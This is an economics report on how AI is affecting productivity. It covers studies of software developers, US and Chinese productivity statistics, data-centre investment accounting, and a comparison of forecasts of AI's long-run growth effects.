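Reviewing became the bottleneck as the number of pull requests roughly tripled and the number of human reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not collapse. But the study could not measure the trouble that code nobody fully understands can cause years later.

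The gain was also much larger in new code. Output rose by 44% in projects the company had created since 2022, and by a statistically unclear 12% in older ones. Banks, airlines and government agencies depend on a lot of old software, so they may gain less than this company. He et al. regard the company as close to a best case because it put no limit on spending on AI tools.

Results from earlier trials varied widely. Developers using AI finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster in several experiments, but experienced open-source developers were 19% slower in a trial with early-2025 tools. He and colleagues suggest that short trials measure only the initial speedup, and that the slower developers were working on mature code.

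### From written code to shipped software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone.

By 2026, many developers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately, so Demirer and colleagues matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers might also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

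Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The increase was much smaller at later stages of producing software.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
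| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version of a program that people can install, so the 30% increase is the closest of these figures to final output. It may still overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

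The study does not cover the kind of business software that He and colleagues' company sells, or programs that companies write only for their own use. A bank's internal program, for example, can save thousands of hours without appearing in an app store.

### Why gains on tasks shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to zero.

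A simplified version has one stage and gives code and human review equal weight:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Code, review and output all start at 1. If AI multiplies code by 2.8 and review stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%.

More review helps much more at that point. With code at 2.8, another 10% of review effort raises output by nearly 10%, from 1.24 to 1.36, so a company should spend its next dollar on reviewing and testing. The company in He and colleagues' study did so partly by handing reviews to AI, which eases the bottleneck only if the AI catches what a human reviewer would have caught.

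Productivity gains shrink again when measured across the whole firm instead of a software team. If software work makes up 10% of a firm's costs and each developer produces 30% more, the firm can make the same products for about 2.3% less, before paying for the AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one of the main tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If the firm uses its lower costs to win customers from a rival, its growth will also be larger than the gain to the country.

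### Measuring the effect on Chinese firms

Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues measured TFP, and neither set out to study Chinese firms. Comparing the accounts of Chinese firms that use AI with those of firms that don't would help fill that gap, but it could overstate AI's effect because better firms tend to adopt first. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern: early adopters were far more productive than the others before they used any AI tool.

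Suppose the TFP of firms that adopt AI rises from 120 to 126, while that of other firms rises from 100 to 103. Comparing the two groups afterwards makes AI users look 22% more productive. But their TFP grew by 5%, against 3% for the other firms, so comparing growth gives an estimated effect of only about 2%.

Even the 2% could be wrong if the better firms were going to grow faster anyway. He and colleagues checked that developers' output had not been rising before they adopted AI, and researchers studying firms can do the same. That check does not help if a firm adopts AI in the same year that it hires a new manager or wins a large order.

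Chinese data have two further problems. Local governments subsidise AI projects, which can inflate a firm's measured productivity. Researchers also often lack direct records of AI use, so they count mentions of AI in companies' annual reports, and companies that want official favour have an incentive to mention it often. A more convincing study would compare firms whose access to AI differed for reasons outside their control, for example because a city gave out vouchers for AI services by lottery.

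### What cheap Chinese models are worth abroad

Foreign firms that adopt a Chinese open-weight model benefit from research that someone else paid for. CSIS gives the example of Airbnb, which relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It adds that if AI is widely used by American companies partly because Chinese models are cheap, some of America's apparent strength in AI diffusion comes from China.

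A firm's gain from using a cheap model depends on how good the model is and how much the firm's workers cost. Suppose an American tool costs $856 a month per developer and raises output by 46%, which are roughly the figures at the company He and colleagues studied. Suppose also that a Chinese model does the same kind of work for 5% of the price, or $43.

If a developer costs $10,000 a month, the Chinese model has to raise output by about 35% to match the American tool's output per dollar. Wages make up most of the cost, so a somewhat worse model is poor value even if it is cheaper. If a developer costs $2,000 a month, the American tool barely pays for itself, and the Chinese model matches it by raising output by less than 5%. Cheap models should therefore matter most in poorer countries, and in uses such as customer service where firms need a huge number of simple answers.

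This argument rests on prices rather than a measured effect. Demirer and colleagues studied agents from American companies, and the developers in He and colleagues' study mainly used American tools. But Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the timing of major model launches. If a Chinese model matches what American models could do six to nine months earlier, its users might see gains similar to those from that earlier generation, at a much lower price.

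Companies can also benefit without using a Chinese model if the threat of losing customers leads American laboratories to charge less. Some of that benefit is a transfer from the laboratories to their customers. Lower prices raise productivity when they allow firms to use AI for work they previously could not afford to automate.

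## National statistics and projections of growth

If AI saves work at enough firms, national productivity should eventually grow faster. The United States publishes output per hour every quarter and total factor productivity (TFP) once a year. China publishes output per worker, and independent economists estimate its TFP. Economists cannot isolate a small effect of AI in either country's figures, so forecasts of AI's long-run effect rest mostly on assumptions.

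### American productivity

American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for that quarter alone, which means that output per hour rose by about 0.9% over the three months and would rise by 3.6% if that pace lasted a year. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the annual rate in the first quarter was only 0.8%.

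Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, smoothed out these swings and put the trend at 2.5% a year in early 2026. That was the highest since the boom of 1997 to 2005, and compares with less than 2% from 2009 to 2019. But year-on-year growth has since slowed from 2.9% to 2.1%, so a new estimate of the trend might be lower. Manufacturing has done much worse, even though American industrial policy aims to strengthen it. Its productivity in early 2026 was still 3% below the 2011 peak, and it rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

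Part of the pickup in productivity growth may come from undercounting hours. Fleming explains that many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics but leave them out of unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. The bureau uses the insurance reports to correct its employment figures, so if those reports miss a growing number of workers, official hours rise too slowly. If true hours grew by 0.8% in a year and official hours by 0.4%, measured growth in output per hour would be 0.4 percentage points too high.

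Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has picked up less than growth in output per hour. The table shows average annual growth in private business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
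| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

In 2025, growth in capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points to the rise in output per hour, and changes in the workforce, such as more education, contributed 0.4. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) almost halved that year, while AI investment boomed. The annual figures are too volatile to show that AI lowered TFP. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, TFP rose by 3.9% in 2021, fell by 1.1% in 2022 and rose by 1.6% in 2023.

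The 2025 figure for total factor productivity (TFP) is preliminary, and the AI boom makes it less certain than usual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts capital into 90 types for earlier years but only six for the latest year, which puts servers in the same group as trucks and machine tools. Servers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so they have to earn back their cost sooner, and statisticians count them as providing more capital services per dollar each year. If companies bought unusually many servers in 2025, the six-type method probably understates capital growth and overstates TFP.

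### AI's part in the American pickup

So far, AI probably explains little of the pickup in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small. They think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June, so it covers little of the second half of the year.

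AI's effect on productivity is most likely to show up in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. But the sector's output per worker was already growing quickly long before chatbots appeared, and its growth has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010.

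The sector has 1.8% of American jobs but produces a larger share of output. If that share is about 6%, the sector's extra six percentage points of growth added roughly 0.4 points to national growth. Additional capital also raises output per worker, so not all of this can be credited to people working better with AI. For example, a cloud company that opens a data centre can sell much more computing with few extra staff.

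Comparisons across industries give similar results. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) groups industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity seems to have grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the differences between the groups were fairly steady over time, and if generative AI were the cause, they should have widened recently.

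The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2026) compared industries' AI use with their productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries, but for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Industries that use a lot of AI are growing quickly, but most were already doing so or are too small to affect the national figure much.

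The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to decide when each industry began to use it heavily. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found in its main model that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs an industry needs. The results were less robust with different assumptions about that timing.

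Goldman Sachs reached much the same conclusion as the Federal Reserve staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that in March 2026 the bank found no link across the whole economy but gains of about 30% in two particular uses. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), however, surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that the executives perceived larger gains than those in measured productivity.

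Some of that difference may be real output that the statistics miss. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of a service from its revenue, so falling prices can distort the figures. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft the same number of contracts and cuts its fees by a third. If the price index misses the cut, the firm appears to produce a third less. Executives could also be overrating a tool they recently bought. None of these studies shows how much each explanation matters.

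### Building data centres and using them

Spending on data centres raises GDP during construction, whether or not they later prove useful. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%.

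Much of this equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending and then removing imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company building a data centre spends $6 billion on imported chips and servers and $4 billion on American construction, software and installation. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Subtracting imports removes foreign production already counted in the investment figure and does not mean that the imports make the country poorer.

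Menzie Chinn calculated in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that, in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The direct contribution of AI investment was therefore close to zero, excluding data-centre buildings and power stations, which Chinn could not separate from other construction. That quarter may have been unusual. Soto and colleagues included data centres and power facilities in their estimate for 2025 and early 2026, and found that the net contribution varied greatly from quarter to quarter, depending on imports.

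Some widely cited figures are higher. White House economists estimated the boost to growth from AI-related investment at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made a similar estimate for more recent growth. Either estimate overstates the contribution if it does not deduct imported equipment.

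Building data centres can add a lot to GDP without raising productivity much, because hours worked rise along with output. Any productivity gains come later, from capital deepening once the servers are running and from higher total factor productivity if businesses use them well. Importing the servers reduces the initial boost to GDP but not these later gains, because servers work equally well wherever they are made.

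The spending can also reduce other activity. Rainey reports that investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres displaced home building. If an electrician moves from a housing project to a data centre, national GDP rises only by the difference between what the electrician produces there and what they would have produced in housing.

### China's two productivity records

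China's official labour productivity rose by 6.1% in 2025, nearly three times the American rate. But *China's Productivity Challenge* (Zhu 2024) estimates that Chinese total factor productivity (TFP) grew by only about 1% a year from 2007 to 2022, down from more than 4% a year from 1978 to 2007. The later rate is close to the American average since 2019, although China still had more foreign technology left to adopt. Zhu's data end in 2022, so they cannot show whether generative AI has affected TFP growth.

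China's output per worker can grow quickly even when total factor productivity (TFP) grows slowly. If output per worker grows by 6.1%, capital per worker grows by 9%, and capital receives half of national income, then the increase in capital per worker accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the growth in output. That leaves 1.6 points for TFP and improvements in workers' skills. A country can sustain this kind of growth only by investing heavily, and each new project tends to add less than the one before unless technology also improves.

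Economists dispute the Chinese estimates because small changes in the method have large effects:

- **Capital's share of income.** If the share in the example were 40% instead of 50%, TFP and skills would account for 2.5 points instead of 1.6.
- **Output.** Local officials have long had career reasons to report fast growth. If true growth were one percentage point lower, TFP growth would be one point lower too.
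- **The price of investment.** Zhu found that, at current prices, investment rose from about 30% of GDP in 1978 to 38% in 2007. At 1978 prices, it fell to 15% by 1990 and recovered only to 25%. The choice of prices changes how much capital China appears to have built up.
- **Hours.** The official figure divides output by workers. If people work longer hours, output per worker rises even if output per hour does not.

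Idle equipment also lowers measured TFP. A data centre running at a quarter of capacity usually counts in full as capital, so the economy appears to produce little from the capital it has. This is a reasonable way to record waste, but it can make a temporary lack of customers look like worse technology.

Zhu used a growth model to test whether investment or total factor productivity (TFP) contributed more to China's growth. Chinese GDP grew by 9.5% a year between 1990 and 2007. Growth would have been 8.5% if the investment rate had stayed at its 1990 level, and 3.5% without any TFP growth. For the years after 2007, Zhu found that TFP growth of 3% instead of 1% would have raised GDP growth by 2.67 percentage points a year. Continued increases in the investment rate and no fall in employment would together have added less than half a percentage point.

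The reason TFP slowed is harder to establish. Zhu attributes the slowdown to a shift after 2007 from reforms that began locally to policies designed by the central government, including industrial policies that misallocated labour and capital. Earlier reforms did often begin locally. In late 1978, for example, villagers in two provinces secretly gave up collective farming, and the central government adopted their system nationally only after it had spread to 45% of villages.

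Industrial policy alone is unlikely to explain a slowdown of this size. After 15 years, TFP growing at 1% a year is more than a third lower than it would be at 4%. The IMF working paper on Chinese industrial policy estimated the loss from misallocation at only 1.2%. That estimate excludes any effect on the pace of innovation, which would have to be enormous to account for the rest. China had also used up several large one-time gains. Zhu cites estimates that lower barriers to trade between Chinese provinces added 2% a year to productivity from 2000 to 2005, and that moving workers out of farming added 1.5% a year from 1978 to 2007.

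The slowdown also started a decade before China's national AI plan and 15 years before the American chip controls, so the AI rivalry did not cause it, though the rivalry could ease or worsen it.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth start from tasks. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, set out the best-known version:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

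The reasoning is the same as for a household budget. If food takes up 5% of a family's spending and its price falls by 20%, the family can buy everything it bought before for 1% less. Acemoglu estimated the two inputs in steps:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work.
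3. AI would reduce labour costs on those tasks by about 27%, an average from early experiments with writing and customer service. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%.
4. The TFP gain would be 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu lowered his estimate of the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) to about 0.53%, because many of the remaining tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. The gain in GDP is somewhat larger than the gain in TFP, because better technology encourages firms to invest more.

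Moderate changes to the inputs produce a much bigger number. The first row of the table uses Acemoglu's inputs and the others are illustrations.

| Work AI could affect | Share of it worth automating | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Added TFP growth per year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 60% | 14.4% | 1.7% | 0.17 points |
| 40% | 60% | 14.4% | 3.5% | 0.34 points |
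| 40% | 60% | 30% | 7.2% | 0.70 points |

Each input in the last row is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the inputs multiply, so the gain is 11 times as large.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests Acemoglu's estimated share of tasks is too low. The 23% came from research on image-recognition systems, which firms often had to commission for a particular job. A language model can do many jobs with little adjustment. Soto and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. AI can now do much work that no chatbot could do when Acemoglu made the estimate.

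It is less clear how much of that work firms will hand over to AI within ten years. In late April 2026, 19.8% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Fleming. But fewer than 6% of the non-technology companies in the S&P 500 had built AI deeply into their business processes in 2025, compared with half of the technology companies.

Acemoglu's figure of 27% for the cost saving has held up better, at least in software. The strongest coding tools speed up individual steps far more, but they raised software releases by only 30%, so each release took about 23% less developer time.

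The most important omission from Acemoglu's formula is AI's effect on research. The formula treats AI as a way to do existing work more cheaply, so the gains stop once firms have automated the tasks. If AI also speeds up the discovery of new products and methods, it can raise growth for much longer. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research, citing its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and its use in studying proteins. New mathematics may take decades to affect output, but faster research on medicines, materials or AI itself could affect it sooner.

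### What produces larger forecasts

In January 2026, the White House published the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which collects forecasts of AI's effect on GDP ranging from about 1% to more than 45%. The sources include Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a university forecasting group), the consultancies Oxford Economics and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), Goldman Sachs, and a BIS paper by Aldasoro and co-authors. The last column shows each forecast converted to extra growth per year.

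| Forecast | Gain in GDP | Years | Added growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 | 0.1 points |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 | 0.2–0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 | 0.7 points |
| PwC | 1–15% | 10 | 0.1–1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and co-authors | 20–45% | 10 | 1.8–3.8 points |

The Goldman Sachs and PwC forecasts cover the world, and the others cover the United States. Aldasoro and co-authors reach 20% to 45% by assuming that AI affects every industry to some degree.

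An older calculation by the economist Robin Hanson gives much higher growth, of 45% or more a year, because it assumes that AI can do everything a human worker does. Normally, extra machines become less useful when there are too few people to work with them, but that limit disappears if machines can do people's jobs too. For example, if $100 of AI and equipment produces $60 of output a year after wear and tear, and the economy reinvests half, the stock of AI and equipment grows by 30% a year, and so does output. The Council of Economic Advisers leaves AI of this kind out of its analysis.

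Forecasts can also change quickly. The Canadian bank BMO reports that Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, then lowered its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. Most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3 points a year over the next decade. BMO notes that Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in a high estimate.

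National statistics will take a long time to show which of the lower forecasts is right. If annual TFP growth varies by about one percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI, a ten-year average is uncertain by about 0.3 points, so an effect of 0.2 points a year could easily go unnoticed even after a decade. An effect of two points a year would be noticeable within a few years, and nothing that large is visible in the American data so far.

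### The White House and IMF projections

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It compares countries' investment, model performance and use of AI, but does not make its own growth forecast. The case for divergence depends on the assumption that countries that lead on these measures will also lead in growth, and cheap open-weight models weaken that assumption.

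The council also argues that the 1.3% boost from investment in early 2025 seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. But that boost came from building data centres and buying equipment, while Acemoglu estimated what AI will add by making work cheaper. The boost is also smaller than Acemoglu's lowest figure, because growth at an annual rate of 1.3% for half a year raises GDP by about 0.65%.

Another of the council's comparisons is similarly weak. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year between the release of ChatGPT and late 2025, compared with 1.1% in the G7. But the partnership was formed only at the end of that period, so it cannot have caused the difference. The council notes elsewhere that American growth was already speeding up before AI while growth in China and Europe was slowing, which could produce a divergence even without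 AI.

IMF economists have modelled divergence between countries more directly. In a paper published in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Cristian Alonso and co-authors forecast a long-run gain for the United States of 4.7% to 19.5%, depending on which workers AI replaces. The gain is at the high end if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, and in that case poorer countries, which have many such workers, fall further behind.

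A later IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Eugenio Cerutti and co-authors, projects each country's gains from AI based on how much of its work AI could affect, how ready it is to use AI, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. It finds that growth could rise more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The assumption about access matters most for China, which has plenty of engineers and work that AI could affect, but cannot buy the best chips.

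### A simulation of both countries

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated the American and Chinese economies over 20 years with several versions of a model. In one version, AI only helps people work. Output then levels off in both countries and the United States stays ahead. In another, AI agents also produce things on their own:

output = human production + AI production

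In one version of Qian and Liu's model, AI production depends on the number of agents, the capital they use and their efficiency. China's output climbs more steeply in this version, and Qian and Liu conclude that China could narrow the gap with the United States or even overtake it under some conditions.

The result follows from the assumptions about the agents. China starts with 149.5 million agents and adds 5 million a year, while the United States starts with 44.5 million and adds about 1.5 million. These starting numbers are estimates of how many people use generative AI at work, which is a poor measure of how much AI can produce alone, because one engineer may run 50 agents while another user asks a chatbot one question a week. The version most favourable to China also assumes that American AI stays equally efficient over time, so Chinese AI can catch up just by continuing to improve.

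A more basic problem is how Qian and Liu set the efficiency of AI. They used GDP in 2010 to estimate how much people could produce without AI, applied that estimate to 2019, and credited the rest of 2019's GDP to AI. Their equations imply that AI produced about 40% of China's GDP and 30% of America's three years before ChatGPT. Most of that was ordinary growth from better education, new factories, software and the move to cities. Some of it was inflation, because they used GDP in current dollars. The simulation shows that a country with more productive agents would grow faster, but its numbers are not a usable forecast for either country.

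### Rivalry in the projections

None of these projections accounts for the effect of rivalry on growth. Acemoglu considers only the United States. The Council of Economic Advisers discusses a race, but the forecasts it collects do not include one. Alonso and co-authors and the later IMF paper link countries, but no government in their models subsidises AI or restricts chips in response to another. Qian and Liu simulate the two countries separately, so events in one do not affect the other. They name policy responses and the spread of technology between countries as subjects for later work.

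Rivalry could affect several terms in Acemoglu's formula. More research could increase the share of tasks that AI can do, and cheap Chinese models could increase the share worth automating. Chip controls could reduce both shares in China by making AI worse and more expensive to run. The studies of subsidies, export controls and AI use do not provide estimates that can be used directly in the formula, because they measure patents, software and company revenue rather than shares of tasks.

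The effect on growth would also depend on whether competition brings AI's gains forward or makes them larger. Suppose AI adds 0.5% a year to American productivity, and competition with China brings every advance forward by six months. Productivity at any later date would be about 0.25% higher than without the competition, but it would grow at the same rate. If competition instead raised the yearly gain from 0.5% to 0.6%, the difference would pass 0.25% within three years and reach about 1% after ten.
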